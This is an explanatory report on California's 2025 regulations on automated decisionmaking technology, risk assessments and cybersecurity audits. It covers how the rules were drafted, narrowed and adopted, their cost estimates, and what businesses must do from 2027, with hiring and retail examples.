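# California's regulations on automated decisionmaking technology, risk assessments and cybersecurity audits

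## The agency, its mandate and the path to adoption

In July 2025 the California Privacy Protection Agency adopted a package of regulations on automated decisions, privacy risk assessments and cybersecurity audits. The agency writes and enforces rules under the California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018 (CCPA), the state's general privacy law, which voters amended in 2020. The package gives Californians rights when a business uses software to make an important decision about them, such as whether to hire them or lend them money. It requires some businesses to assess the privacy risks of what they do with people's data, and some to have an independent audit each year of how they protect it. Two smaller parts revise the older CCPA regulations and clarify when insurance companies must follow the CCPA.

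The regulations took effect on January 1, 2026, but several of the main duties start later. In its announcement of the final approval, *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy*, the California Privacy Protection Agency gave businesses until January 1, 2027 to meet the requirements on automated decisions and set the first filings on risk assessments and audits for April 2028. As of December 2026, the agency, which now also uses the name CalPrivacy, has turned to other rules and scheduled a hearing for January 20, 2027 on opt-out preference signals, the browser settings that tell websites not to sell a person's data.

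The package adds nineteen sections to the California Code of Regulations and amends thirty existing ones, according to the list in the California Office of Administrative Law's *Notice of Approval of Regulatory Action* (2025). Under section 7000 of the California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations*, a business that violates the regulations violates the CCPA itself and faces the same remedies.

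### Proposition 24

The state legislature passed the original CCPA in 2018 and left the attorney general to write its regulations and enforce it. In November 2020 voters approved Proposition 24, a ballot measure that rewrote much of the act and created a specialized regulator. The *California Privacy Rights Act* (2020), as the measure is formally named, gave the new agency "full administrative power, authority, and jurisdiction" to implement and enforce the CCPA. A five-member board governs the agency. The governor appoints the chair and one other member, and the attorney general, the Senate Rules Committee and the speaker of the Assembly appoint one each. They choose from Californians with expertise in privacy, technology and consumer rights. The provision establishing the agency took effect on December 16, 2020, according to Counsel Stack's *California § 1798.199.10*, and the appointing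 officials then had 90 days to fill the first board.

Proposition 24 also required the rules in this package, in two paragraphs of Civil Code section 1798.185. Paragraph (a)(14) covers businesses whose handling of personal information presents a significant risk to consumers' privacy or security. The regulations must require those businesses to perform a thorough and independent cybersecurity audit every year and to submit risk assessments to the agency regularly. The assessments must weigh the benefits of a data use to the business, the consumer, other stakeholders and the public against the potential risks to the consumer's rights. Their statutory goal is to restrict or prohibit the data use if the privacy risks outweigh the benefits.

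Paragraph (a)(15) calls for regulations on access and opt-out rights where businesses use automated decisionmaking technology (ADMT), including profiling. A business answering an access request must provide meaningful information about the logic involved and describe the likely outcome for the person who asked.

The statute offers little other guidance on ADMT. It does not define the term, and it does not say which decisions should trigger the rights or whether a system that only advises a human should count. The agency had to answer these questions, and most of the later disputes were over how broadly it could read a few lines of statute. In March 2024, Lydia de la Torre, then a board member, warned her colleagues that the voters had delegated only limited authority. She argued that if the agency exceeded it, it could lose both the rules and the delegation itself in court (California Privacy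 Protection Agency, *Transcription of Recorded Public Meeting*, 2024).

In November of that year, the board's chair, Jennifer Urban, instead emphasized the agency's legal obligation. "This is a question of us being mandated to do it," she said, according to *CPPA to initiate formal ADMT rulemaking process as executive director set to depart* (2024), by the privacy professionals' association IAPP. Proposition 24 had called for final regulations by July 1, 2022. The agency had missed that date by years, and the California Chamber of Commerce had sued it over the delay. The two positions are compatible because the statute plainly required the agency to issue rules on ADMT but left their breadth mostly open.

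### Who and what the CCPA covers

A "business" under the CCPA is a for-profit entity that does business in California, collects Californians' personal information or has others collect it, and decides why and how to process it. It must also meet at least one of three tests:

- gross revenue above $26,625,000 in the preceding calendar year;
- buying, selling or sharing the personal information of 100,000 or more consumers or households a year;
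- earning at least half of its annual revenue from selling or sharing personal information.

The revenue test began at $25 million, and the CCPA ties it to the Consumer Price Index. The current figure dates from January 1, 2025, when the adjusted amounts mentioned in the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* took effect. The next adjustment is due in January 2027. A business "shares" personal information, in the sense used here, only when it passes the information to a third party for advertising based on a person's activity across different companies' sites and services.

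The regulations can apply to a company headquartered anywhere, so a lender in New York is covered if it has enough Californian customers. They do not cover government bodies or many nonprofits, because these do not operate for the profit of owners. A county that screens benefit claims with an automated system is therefore not covered, even if the result matters greatly to the claimant. Covered businesses do not necessarily face every new duty, because the audits, the risk assessments and the ADMT rules each apply under different conditions.

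Under the CCPA, a "consumer" is any natural person who resides in California, whether or not that person has ever bought anything from the business. The term includes employees, job applicants and independent contractors who live in the state. An engineer who lives in Nevada and works remotely for a San Francisco company is generally not a consumer. The CCPA at first exempted most of the data that employers hold about workers, but that exemption lapsed on January 1, 2023, shortly before the agency began work on this package. Because the law covers workers, unions spoke at the agency's meetings alongside advertisers and chambers of commerce.

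Personal information is information that identifies, relates to, describes or could reasonably be linked, directly or indirectly, with a particular consumer or household. It includes names, account numbers, browsing histories, location trails and the inferences a company draws from them, but not publicly available information. Since January 2025, the definition has expressly included certain digital formats of stored data, including AI systems that can output personal information. Sensitive personal information is a subset that includes Social Security numbers, precise location, health data and, also since January 2025, neural data.

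Profiling is automated processing of personal information to evaluate something about a person, for example by analyzing or predicting their performance at work, economic situation, health, interests, reliability, behavior or movements. The adopted text also lists intelligence, ability, aptitude and predispositions. Under the final regulations, a technology is ADMT if it processes personal information and uses computation to replace or substantially replace human decisionmaking. Software that scores job applicants is always profiling them, but it is ADMT only if the score replaces or substantially replaces a person's judgment. The ADMT definition can cover decisions that involve no profiling, but it excludes profiling that only informs a human decision. A law firm's summary, Bass, Berry & Sims' *Navigating the CPPA's New Regulations on Automated Decision-Making, Risk Assessments, and Cybersecurity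 Audits*, is therefore only partly right to call the definition broader than the profiling that other privacy laws regulate.

### How a California rulemaking works

Before a California state agency can put a regulation into force, it must publish a formal notice with the proposed text and its reasons, then give the public at least 45 days to comment in writing. If the agency makes substantial changes in response, it must publish those too and take comments for at least another 15 days. As the law firm Alston & Bird explained when the package was still in draft, the agency has one year from the notice's publication to finish the process and submit the complete file to the Office of Administrative Law (OAL).

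OAL checks whether the agency had legal authority for a regulation, showed that it was necessary, wrote it clearly and kept it consistent with other law. It does not judge whether the regulation is good policy. Under the Government Code, OAL has 30 working days for this review, which in practice means about six weeks. Another firm, Faegre Drinker (2025), gave the period as 30 days.

Because the deadline for finishing a rule runs from the formal notice, an agency has good reason to settle its disagreements before publishing one. This agency took 21 months to get from its first call for comments to the formal notice, and another eight to reach the final vote.

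### The drafts and the board's votes

The California Privacy Protection Agency took preliminary comments from February 10 to March 27, 2023, according to its rulemaking page, *CCPA Updates, Cybersecurity Audits, Risk Assessments, Automated Decisionmaking Technology (ADMT), and Insurance Regulations*. The first draft of the ADMT rules followed on November 27, 2023, according to the timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Administrative Law adopted regulations under California Consumer Privacy Act*.

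The board took up the drafts on December 8. All five members voted to move the cybersecurity audit rules toward formal rulemaking. All five also voted to send the ADMT and risk assessment drafts back to staff for revision, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Summary table of motions*.

The board considered revised drafts on March 8, 2024. It advanced the updates to the older regulations 5-0, but the ADMT and risk assessment rules only 3-2. Urban, Vinhcent Le and Jeffrey Worthe voted in favor; de la Torre and Alastair Mactaggart voted against. Mactaggart thought the agency was reading its mandate too broadly, though he had helped create that mandate as the founder of Californians for Consumer Privacy, the group behind Proposition 24. IAPP's *After contentious meeting, CPPA moves AI rules forward* called him the chief architect of the state's privacy act.

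In practice, the March motion, which passed with three votes, only allowed staff to prepare the paperwork for a formal rulemaking. Its wording authorized them to go as far as opening the 45-day comment period. However, the law blog Inside Privacy's *California Privacy Protection Agency Takes Next Step on New Automated Decision-Making Regulations* (2024) pointed out that, according to staff at the meeting, the board would have to review the drafts and vote again before that could happen.

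The agency held public sessions on the drafts in Los Angeles, Fresno and Sacramento on May 13, 15 and 22. In July it released a combined draft of several hundred pages, four days before a board meeting. The board deferred action on the draft at that July 16 meeting, according to Snell, Hegel and colleagues (2024).

In the decisive vote, on November 8, 2024, the board sent the whole package to formal rulemaking 4-1. Urban, Le, Worthe and Drew Liebert, who had joined the board by then, voted in favor, and Mactaggart voted against. De la Torre had already left the board. At the end of the meeting, Ashkan Soltani, the executive director since 2021, announced that he would resign in January, so the agency changed leaders in the middle of its largest rulemaking.

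### Formal rulemaking and approval

The agency published its notice on November 22, 2024, with comments due by January 14, 2025. On January 13, after wildfires struck Los Angeles, the agency extended the deadline to February 19. The public had 89 days to comment, close to twice the legal minimum, and the agency held virtual hearings on both deadline dates.

On May 1, 2025 the board voted 5-0 to publish a modified text, considerably narrower after objections from business groups and the governor. The board took comments on the changes from May 9 to June 2 and received hundreds, but the agency concluded that no further substantive changes were needed. On July 24 the board adopted the package 5-0. Mactaggart voted for it this time. IAPP reported that he told the meeting "Nothing is written in stone" and said the board could return to anything that proved unworkable. The move from 3-2 to 5-0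 is only limited evidence that members changed their minds, because one of the two original dissenters had left and the text had changed since the earlier vote.

The agency filed the package with OAL on August 8, more than three months before its one-year deadline. OAL approved it on September 22, the thirtieth working day after filing. Digital Policy Alert dates the approval to September 23, when the agency announced it, but OAL's signed notice gives September 22. California regulations normally take effect on one of four fixed dates a year. For those filed with the secretary of state between September and November, that date is January 1, so OAL's notice made the package effective on January 1, 2026.

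## How the automated decision rules were narrowed

The automated decision rules that the board adopted in July 2025 cover much less than the version it published for comment in November 2024. The agency removed advertising, the training of AI systems and most monitoring of workers and students from the rules. It also stopped treating software as automated decisionmaking technology when a person makes a real decision with its help. The board had agreed to most of the changes nearly three weeks before Governor Gavin Newsom wrote to the agency in April 2025, though some critics blame him for them.

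### The November 2024 draft

The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2024) classified a technology that processed personal information as ADMT if a business used its computations to carry out a decision, replace human decisionmaking or "substantially facilitate" it. A tool substantially facilitated a decision if the person deciding used its output as a key factor. So if a recruiter relied mainly on a software score to choose among applicants, the software was ADMT, even if the recruiter also read the applications and made the final choice.

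The draft excluded everyday tools such as calculators, spellcheckers and spreadsheets, unless a business used them to do the same job as ADMT. A manager could use a spreadsheet to add up the scores that colleagues had given junior employees without it counting as ADMT. But the spreadsheet would count if the business used it to find out statistically what its best managers had in common, and then promoted the junior employees who shared those traits.

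A business took on duties only if it used ADMT in one of three ways:

- for a significant decision, meaning one that provided, denied or resulted in "access to" anything on a list: housing, insurance, education, work or pay, healthcare, loans and other financial services, criminal justice services such as bail bonds, and essential goods such as groceries and fuel;
- for "extensive profiling", which meant profiling workers, students or applicants through systematic observation, profiling people in places open to the public, or profiling anyone for behavioral advertising;
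- for training ADMT that was capable of making significant decisions, identifying people, analyzing their bodies or emotions, or generating deepfakes.

The business then had to give people a Pre-use Notice and let them opt out. It also had to explain on request how it had used the technology on them, unless it had only trained a system. The draft had several exceptions to the opt-out. For example, a business could let people appeal a significant decision to a qualified human reviewer instead. None of the exceptions covered behavioral advertising or training.

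The CCPA already let people stop a business from passing their data to others for advertising. The draft advertising rule would also have let them opt out of advertising based on their activity on a business's own sites and apps. The board approved this idea in December 2023 on a subcommittee's recommendation, according to the transcript of its April 4, 2025 meeting (California Privacy Protection Agency, 2025).

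### Objections and replies

The agency received 630 comment submissions. About 430 came from a letter-writing campaign that supported the draft, about 165 from industry and 13 from civil society organizations. The board's chair, Jennifer Urban, pointed out that these totals are a poor measure of support because 56 labor, consumer and civil liberties groups had joined in a single comment.

The California Chamber of Commerce set out the main legal objections in *CCPA Rulemaking* (2025). It argued that the statute covers only technology that is automated and makes decisions. On this view, the statute does not cover software that supports a human decision, systems whose decisions a human can overturn, or the training of a system, since training makes no decision about anyone. The chamber also denied that voters had created a separate right to opt out of ADMT. It argued that the agency could only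 explain how existing rights over the sale and sharing of data and the use of sensitive data apply when a business uses ADMT. It objected, too, that the agency was enacting by regulation measures the legislature had considered and dropped, such as a 2024 bill that would have required impact assessments for automated decisions.

Eighteen members of the California Legislature went further in *Public Comment on ADMT Regulations* (2025), writing that the agency had no authority to regulate AI of any kind. They asked it to cut the rules back to the specific issue in the statute. They also objected to the cost, citing the agency's own forecast of $3.5 billion in the first year and 98,000 initial job losses.

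Jake Snow, an attorney at the ACLU of Northern California, disagreed, saying the agency had "really broad authority" to make such rules, according to KQED's *Newsom Signals to California Privacy Watchdog That He's on Big Tech's Side*. He considered AI rules part of privacy law because they govern how much control people have over the use of information about them. Stocktonia reported that a coalition of nearly 30 unions, digital rights groups and privacy groups wrote to the agency in April, urging it to keep working to regulate AI and protect consumers, students and workers. Civil society groups had asked for an even broader definition than the draft's, covering any technology that assists a decision.

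Alastair Mactaggart was the board member most worried about lawsuits. He told the April 4 meeting that if the agency passed the rules, "we'll be sued repeatedly and by many parties." He listed six possible grounds, including that the Pre-use Notice forced businesses to speak, in violation of the First Amendment, and that the agency had invented the term "behavioral advertising" without any basis in the statute. He also feared that the rules would help those who wanted Congress to override California's privacy law altogether. He moved that staff write a public report on the legal risks and pause the rules in the meantime.

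The agency's general counsel, Philip Laird, replied that staff had already done the legal research and given the board confidential advice several times. When another member, Jeffrey Worthe, suggested taking ADMT out of the package, Urban warned that this would create a new legal risk, given the agency's mandate. The board never voted on Mactaggart's motion, according to *CPPA Board Grapples with Public Concerns* (2025), an account of the meeting by the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Staff agreed to look into the First Amendment questions.

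Newsom's letter followed on April 23, according to Fisher Phillips' *Battle Over California's Proposed AI Rules*. He wrote that the draft could have "significant unintended consequences and impose substantial costs", and that the agency could meet its obligations under Proposition 24 "without venturing into areas beyond its mandate." Snow called it unfortunate to see so many industry talking points in a letter from the governor.

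### What the statute supports

One paragraph of Proposition 24 calls for rules on "access and opt-out rights" for ADMT, "including profiling". It supports some parts of the draft much better than others.

The chamber's claim that there is no separate opt-out is hard to accept. People could already opt out of the sale and sharing of their data, and limit the use of sensitive data, whether or not a business used ADMT. If the paragraph only confirmed those rights, its reference to opt-outs would add almost nothing. The agency never adopted the chamber's reading, and the final rules include an opt-out specific to ADMT.

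The words "including profiling" also help the agency. The CCPA's definition of profiling covers evaluations of a person's interests and behavior, whether or not a decision follows, so an advertising profile fits it. Urban noted that the definition was much broader than anything the draft covered. The paragraph can also be read to cover profiling only when it leads to a decision, because it mentions profiling as a kind of decisionmaking technology, but the text does not require that reading.

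The phrase "substantially facilitate" is a closer call. "Automated decisionmaking" most naturally describes a machine that decides, which favors the chamber. But Mactaggart, who helped write Proposition 24, told the board that the drafters had taken the language from the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and deliberately left out the word "solely". The GDPR's rule covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, which the drafters saw as a "huge loophole". Mactaggart now wished they had kept the word. Without it, though, the statute can cover systems in which a human plays some part. The chamber's test would exclude any system whose decisions a human has the power to overturn, which would in effect put "solely" back.

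The training rule had the weakest statutory basis. The paragraph on ADMT covers a business's use of the technology, and a business that trains a system on someone's data is not yet using the system on that person. The agency had a stronger basis for requiring risk assessments for training, because the separate paragraph on risk assessments applies when a use of data presents a significant risk to privacy.

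The legislators were right that Proposition 24 does not mention AI, but the CCPA regulates what businesses do with personal information, whatever software they use. The agency had no mandate to regulate AI as such, but it could regulate a hiring algorithm without one. No court has ruled on these arguments about the draft, because the agency narrowed it before adopting any rules.

### From the draft to the final text

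The table compares the two texts and adds where the board stood on April 4, before the governor wrote.

| Provision | November 2024 draft | Final ADMT rules | Board on April 4, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of ADMT | Replaces or substantially facilitates human decisionmaking | Replaces or substantially replaces it | Chose the narrower wording |
| Significant decisions | Included "access to" services, insurance, criminal justice and essential goods | All four removed | Agreed to drop "access to" and several categories |
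| Behavioral advertising | Covered | Not covered | Agreed to remove it for a business's own data |
| The term "artificial intelligence" | Defined, and used in the risk assessment rules | Removed throughout the package | Urban raised the option and Worthe backed it |
| Training of ADMT | Covered if the system was capable of certain uses | Not covered | Wanted it narrower, but left the extent unclear |
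| Profiling of workers and students | Covered | Covered only if it feeds a significant decision made by ADMT | Asked staff for examples |
| Profiling in public places | Covered | Not covered as such | Asked staff for examples |

The change from "facilitate" to "replace" probably matters most, because every duty in the ADMT rules depends on the definition of ADMT. A recruiter who relies mainly on a score but weighs it against other information no longer triggers the rules. The business must still show real human involvement, so having a person merely approve whatever the software recommends is not enough. In its final statement of reasons, the California Privacy Protection Agency explained that it wanted to focus on the higher-risk use of ADMT without any human involvement, and to bring its definition closer to those in other jurisdictions. Staff had drawn on the GDPR and Colorado's privacy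 rules but could not copy either one, because California's rulemaking law requires more precise wording.

The agency gave mostly practical reasons for the other cuts. It removed insurance, criminal justice and essential goods to "simplify implementation for businesses at this time", and it gave much the same reason for removing behavioral advertising. It deleted the definition of AI because the rules no longer used the term, but added that the rules may still apply when AI processes personal information. The agency did not concede in explaining these changes that it had lacked authority, and it expressly left open revisiting the definitions of ADMT and significant decision in later rulemaking. This is consistent with its lawyers' statement to the board in April that the agency had the authority and that using it was a policy choice.

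The agency also dropped two protections for people who do face a significant decision. The draft would have required businesses to check that any tools they used to analyze faces, voices or emotions worked and did not discriminate, and to notify people after an adverse significant decision. The agency removed the first requirement to reduce the evaluations it required and the second to reduce the number of notices.

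### How much the governor's letter changed

On April 4, the board settled the definition of ADMT, most of the cuts to significant decisions and the removal of behavioral advertising. Bloomberg Law's *California Privacy Agency Cuts Back AI Rules Amid Tech Pressure* (2025) appeared the next day, 18 days before Newsom's letter. Stocktonia described Newsom as supporting a proposal to roll the rules back, which also suggests he was endorsing changes already under way.

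The letter could have influenced the board's decisions on training and on profiling at work, at school and in public. Bloomberg Law reported that the board had eliminated the training requirements on April 4. Wilson Sonsini, in a more detailed account, wrote that the board wanted to narrow them and that it was unclear whether this applied to the opt-out. The board had declined to remove the profiling rules and had asked for examples instead. The revised text, which the board voted to publish on May 1, no longer treated training or these kinds of profiling as separate triggers for ADMT duties. But staff had already offered removal as an option in April, so the board might well have chosen it without the letter.

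Newsom may have had significant influence. He wrote that his office had been relaying its concerns to agency staff "over the last year", but the public meetings don't show how much those conversations shaped the options that staff drew up. Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group that opposed the cuts, put Mactaggart's doubts first, followed by industry opposition and the letters from the governor and legislators, which seems about the right order.

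In April, staff offered the board three definitions of ADMT, and it chose the middle one. It rejected both the broad definition that civil society groups had proposed and the one that many businesses preferred, which covered only solely automated decisions. In May, a lobbyist for the California African-American Chamber of Commerce called the revised text a "step in the right direction", according to Privacy Daily's *Calif Privacy Agency Provides More Time to Digest Revised ADMT Draft* (2025). But when the board adopted the rules in July, the state chamber of commerce complained that it had seemingly ignored the suggestions of the governor and the legislators (CalChamber, 2025).

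The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, took the opposite view in *Californians Deserve Better Than Newsom's 'DOGE, But Better'*. It attributed the cuts to lobbying by the technology industry and warned that automated decisions in the deleted categories can seriously affect people's lives. The chamber's complaint is hard to reconcile with the table above. EPIC's account fits the record better, although it gives the governor a larger role than the dates support.

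### A retailer's own advertising

Suppose an online sports shop records which pages its customers visit. Its software puts a customer who often looks at running shoes in a group labeled "runners" and shows her shoe advertisements when she returns the following week. The shop uses only data about activity on its own site and does not share it.

Under the draft, the shop's use of the software counted as profiling her for behavioral advertising. Before the software processed her data, the shop had to give her a Pre-use Notice explaining how the software sorted customers into groups and how the groups were used to choose advertisements. She could opt out, and the shop could not rely on any of the exceptions. She could also ask how the shop had used the technology on her. The shop also had to conduct a risk assessment.

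None of this applies under the final rules, because behavioral advertising is no longer a trigger and the definition of a significant decision now expressly excludes advertising to a consumer. If the shop instead passed her browsing history to an advertising company to show her ads on other sites, she could still opt out under the older CCPA rules, and the shop would still need a risk assessment.

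Opponents sometimes overstated the draft's reach. The draft excluded contextual advertising, which depends on what a person is looking at now and not on a stored profile, as long as the business did not use the data to build a profile or disclose it to a third party. The shop could have shown an advertisement for socks beside a page of running shoes without any new duty. Privacy World's *Navigating California's Evolving Privacy Landscape* (2024) nevertheless described the draft as covering contextual advertising. Mactaggart made a similar claim on April 4, and Urban and the agency's lawyers corrected him.

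He had a better point about the phrase "access to". He asked whether a grocery store that shows a coupon to one customer and not to another has denied the second an opportunity. The answer was unclear because the draft listed groceries as essential goods. The final text removes the doubt by deleting the phrase and the essential goods category and by excluding advertising.

### The economic estimates

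The agency estimated that the November 2024 draft of the whole package would cost businesses $9.725 billion over ten years. It estimated $4.835 billion for the final text.

Part of this drop came from a correction to the agency's calculation rather than from changes to the rules. The agency had originally assumed that only some businesses would save time on their cybersecurity audits because they already followed a recognized security framework. It later decided that existing law already required reasonable security from all businesses, so it applied the 30 percent saving in hours to every one. Changes to the audit rules, which the agency expected to cut hours by another 25 percent, also lowered the estimate. Removing behavioral advertising reduced the number of businesses that need risk assessments by only 2 percent.

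The ADMT rules account for $448 million of the final total, or 9 percent, while the audits account for 71 percent. The agency assumed that 10 percent of covered businesses, or 5,233 firms, would have to comply with the ADMT rules. That share is rough because the agency based it on its own "knowledge and expertise" rather than a survey. The forecast of first-year job losses, which had alarmed the legislators, fell only slightly, from 98,000 to 92,000.

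The agency estimated that the revised rules would bring benefits of $282 billion over ten years, up from $186 billion for the draft. The increase is odd, because the revised rules are lighter and phased in later. The agency cited the cumulative reduction in cybercrime once the rules are fully in force, but that would have applied to the draft too. The whole $282 billion is losses that businesses would avoid through less cybercrime, which the agency credits only to the audits and risk assessments. It put no dollar value on the benefits of the ADMT rules, such as greater transparency and control for consumers. The estimates therefore can't show whether the ADMT rules are worth their cost, or whether the savings from narrowing them outweigh the lost benefits.

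## What businesses using automated decisions must do from 2027

The ADMT rules apply only to businesses that use ADMT to make significant decisions about Californians. Businesses that already do so have until January 1, 2027 to comply, and those that start later must comply from their first use. They must notify people in advance, explain the decision to anyone who asks, and in many cases offer an opt-out or an appeal.

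### Whether the tool is ADMT

A tool is ADMT only if it replaces or substantially replaces human decisionmaking. Under section 7001(e) of the California Privacy Protection Agency's regulations, a business substantially replaces human decisionmaking if it uses the technology's output to make a decision without human involvement. For a decision to have human involvement, the person reviewing the output must:

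- know how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision;
- review and analyze the output, and any other information relevant to making or changing the decision;
- have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

A manager who understands the score meets the test only if they also review the rest of the file and have the authority to depart from the score.

Like the draft, the final definition excludes ordinary tools such as calculators and spreadsheets, provided they do not replace human decisionmaking. Some commenters asked the California Privacy Protection Agency to also exclude decisions based solely on a calculator and the software that recruiters use to narrow a pool of applicants by keyword. The agency refused both requests in *FSOR Appendix B*, its replies to comments on the revised text. A keyword search that eliminates job applicants without human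 involvement is therefore ADMT, even if the software is simple. The rules likewise cover AI agents that automate routine business functions if a business uses them as ADMT to make a significant decision.

### Whether the decision is significant

Under section 7001(ddd), a decision is significant if it results in the provision or denial of any of the following:

- **Financial or lending services:** credit and loans, money transfers, deposit and checking accounts, check cashing, and installment plans.
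- **Housing:** permanent or temporary, except where the software looks solely at whether a place is vacant or the person has paid.
- **Education:** admission, degrees and certificates, suspension, and expulsion.
- **Work:** hiring, pay, promotion, demotion, suspension and termination, and the assignment of work to employees.
- **Healthcare services:** diagnosis, prevention and treatment, and the assessment or care of a person's health.

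Advertising to a consumer is never a significant decision. Approvals and refusals both count as significant decisions, so a rental applicant who is approved has the same right to an explanation as one who is refused.

When a delivery or ride-hailing app automatically assigns a job to a driver, that is a significant decision if the driver is an employee, but not if the driver is an independent contractor. Automatically setting a driver's pay for each job is a significant decision in either case.

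The rules cover less of finance and healthcare than may appear from the list, because the CCPA exempts much of the data that federal privacy laws already protect, including many bank customers' records and most patient records. The 2024 draft mentioned these exemptions in its definition of a significant decision, but the California Privacy Protection Agency removed the references because it thought the CCPA was clear enough without them.

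### The Pre-use Notice

A business must give the Pre-use Notice when or before it collects the information it plans to process with ADMT. If it already holds the information for another purpose, it must give the notice before using ADMT to process it. The business can include the Pre-use Notice in the notice that the CCPA already requires when it collects data, and one Pre-use Notice can cover several tools or purposes.

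Section 7220 requires the notice to explain, in plain language, the specific purpose of the ADMT. A phrase such as "to make a significant decision" is too generic. The notice must also explain:

- which categories of personal information affect the output;
- what kind of output the tool produces, such as a score, and how the business uses it to decide;
- how people can opt out and how the business will decide about those who do, or which exception it relies on instead;
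- how people can ask for an explanation of the ADMT's use, and that the business may not retaliate against them for using their rights.

If a person takes part in the decision without meeting the human involvement test, the explanation may include what that person does. An employer whose recruiter approves every recommendation without reading it could therefore have to disclose this to applicants.

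### The opt-out and its exceptions

A business must offer at least two ways to opt out. If it deals with people online, one must be a form linked from the Pre-use Notice. A cookie banner is not enough by itself, because cookies concern the collection of data and not necessarily its use in ADMT. The business can't make people create an account or formally verify their identity to opt out, though it may ask for the information it needs to find their data.

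If someone opts out before the processing starts, the business must not start it. If the person opts out later, the business must stop within 15 business days and instruct its service providers to stop too. It must then generally wait 12 months before asking the person to consent to the same use. Opting out late is much less useful than opting out early, because section 7221 does not require a business to reopen a decision it has already made.

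Section 7221(b) has three exceptions. A business does not have to offer an opt-out in these cases:

1. It lets people appeal the decision to a human reviewer who can overturn it. The reviewer must meet much the same standard as in the human involvement test and must also consider any information the person submits.
2. It uses the ADMT for hiring or admissions, solely to assess a person's ability to perform at work or in an educational program. The ADMT must work for that purpose and must not unlawfully discriminate.
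3. It uses the ADMT solely to assign work or set pay, and the ADMT meets the same two conditions.

The draft would have made the second and third exceptions harder to use by requiring a business to evaluate the tool in advance and adopt policies and training to ensure that it worked and did not discriminate. The final text requires only that the tool works and does not unlawfully discriminate. This means less paperwork, but a business that never tests its tool risks relying on an exception it was never entitled to, because the tool may turn out to discriminate unlawfully.

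The draft had a further exception for security, fraud prevention and safety, but the California Privacy Protection Agency deleted it. The agency had said in a fact sheet on an earlier draft that this exception would apply only to the profiling of workers and students and of people in public places. Neither kind of profiling is a separate trigger in the final rules. The agency also considered whether businesses still needed the exception for significant decisions, and concluded that they could protect themselves well enough by offering an appeal and by refusing opt-out requests they reasonably believe are fraudulent.

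The deletion could affect, for example, a large landlord whose software automatically rejects rental applications that it flags as likely identity fraud. The landlord can't refuse to offer an opt-out just because the tool prevents fraud. It must offer either the opt-out or a human appeal, since the other two exceptions don't apply to housing. The final rules protect security more narrowly, by letting the landlord leave out of its notices and explanations any details that would help people defeat the fraud checks.

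### Access to the logic and the outcome

Under section 7222, a person can ask how a business used ADMT on them. The business must explain its specific purpose in using the ADMT, the logic of the ADMT and the outcome, including how it used the output to reach the decision. The explanation of the logic must let the person understand how the ADMT processed their information to produce its output, and may include the parameters and the person's score. If the business plans to use the same output for another significant decision, it must explain that too.

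The business has 10 business days to confirm that it received the request and 45 calendar days to answer. It can extend the 45 days to 90 if it tells the person why. The same deadlines apply to appeals. The business must verify the identity of anyone who requests access or files an appeal, so that it doesn't disclose one person's information to another. If it used ADMT on someone more than four times in 12 months, it can summarize the outputs and the logic instead of explaining each use.

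The business does not have to disclose trade secrets, but it must still explain what it can without revealing them. A lender, for example, could withhold its scoring formula and still tell an applicant that a short employment history lowered their score. The exemption could weaken the right considerably, because vendors often treat the weights in a scoring formula as secret. The regulations do not specify how much detail is enough when an explanation would reveal part of a secret.

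### A hiring example

Suppose an employer covered by the CCPA advertises one job and receives 1,000 applications from Californians. Its software scores them all, rejects 950 without anyone reading them and sends the other 50 to a recruiter. She reads those 50 in full, considers the scores and can choose whomever she likes.

The software replaced human decisionmaking in hiring for the 950 applicants it rejected, so the ADMT rules apply. The employer must give the Pre-use Notice to all 1,000 applicants because it can't know in advance whom the software will reject. All 1,000 can also opt out. If 40 do so in time, the software may not score them, and the employer must consider them through the alternative process described in its notice.

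The 50 are a harder case because the recruiter's decision about them has human involvement, but the software alone let them through. The employer could argue that passing a screen is not being hired, but one example in section 7220 describes résumé-screening software as determining which applicants a business will hire. The safer course is to answer access requests from all 1,000.

The table shows how the result changes if the employer relies on an exception or has a person properly review every application.

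| Employer's approach | Pre-use Notice | Opt-out | Human appeal | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No exception | All 1,000 | All 1,000 | Not required | The 950, and arguably the 50 |
| Hiring exception | All 1,000, naming the exception | None | Not required | The 950, and arguably the 50 |
| Human appeal exception | All 1,000, with instructions for appealing | None | The 950 | The 950, and arguably the 50 |
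| Proper human review of all 1,000 | None | None | None | None |

The hiring exception will probably appeal most to employers, because it leaves the 950 with only a notice and a right to an explanation. But it applies only if the software assesses nothing except their ability to do the job. The regulations' definition of performance at work excludes interest in unionizing, interest in finding another job, and location when off duty. So the exception probably does not apply if the software also lowers the scores of applicants who seem likely to leave for another employer.

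Under the human appeal exception, each of the 950 applicants can ask a person to reconsider. If 60 do, the reviewer must examine their applications and anything they add. But the reviewer may take up to 90 days, and the employer does not have to keep the job open during that time. Applicants must also start the appeal themselves, because the agency dropped the draft's requirement to notify people after an adverse decision.

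In the first three cases, the employer also needs a risk assessment for the software.

### Whether adding a reviewer is a loophole

Critics worry about the narrower definition in the last row of the table. Some commenters told the agency that it would let companies escape the rules with a bare minimum of human involvement. Others wrote that businesses had already used this strategy to get around New York City's Local Law 144, which covers automated tools in employment decisions. Several pointed to automation bias, people's tendency to rely too heavily on what a machine recommends. One proposal would have required that reviewers have enough time and resources, and a thorough description of the system's logic from its developer.

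The agency replied that a business "cannot self-certify out of coverage". It considered the proposed wording unnecessary because analyzing an output already "includes devoting the necessary time and resources". It added that other laws prohibit unlawful discrimination whether or not a business uses ADMT.

Suppose the employer in the example asks its recruiter to review the 950 rejections. Spending five minutes on each would take her 79 hours, and the software would no longer be ADMT if she really considered each application. At ten seconds each, she would finish in less than three hours but could hardly have analyzed the score and the other relevant information, so the employer would still be using ADMT, even if its policy called for human review. Checking only a sample would not be enough either. Some businesses asked the agency to require that reviewers be able to analyze outputs when appropriate,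 rather than that they review each result, but the agency declined to change the text.

A business that adds a token human reviewer is still covered by the rules, and meaningful review removes much of the saving from automation. Littler, a law firm that represents employers, advises them that adequate human review takes a tool outside the rules, and that such review may require policies and training.

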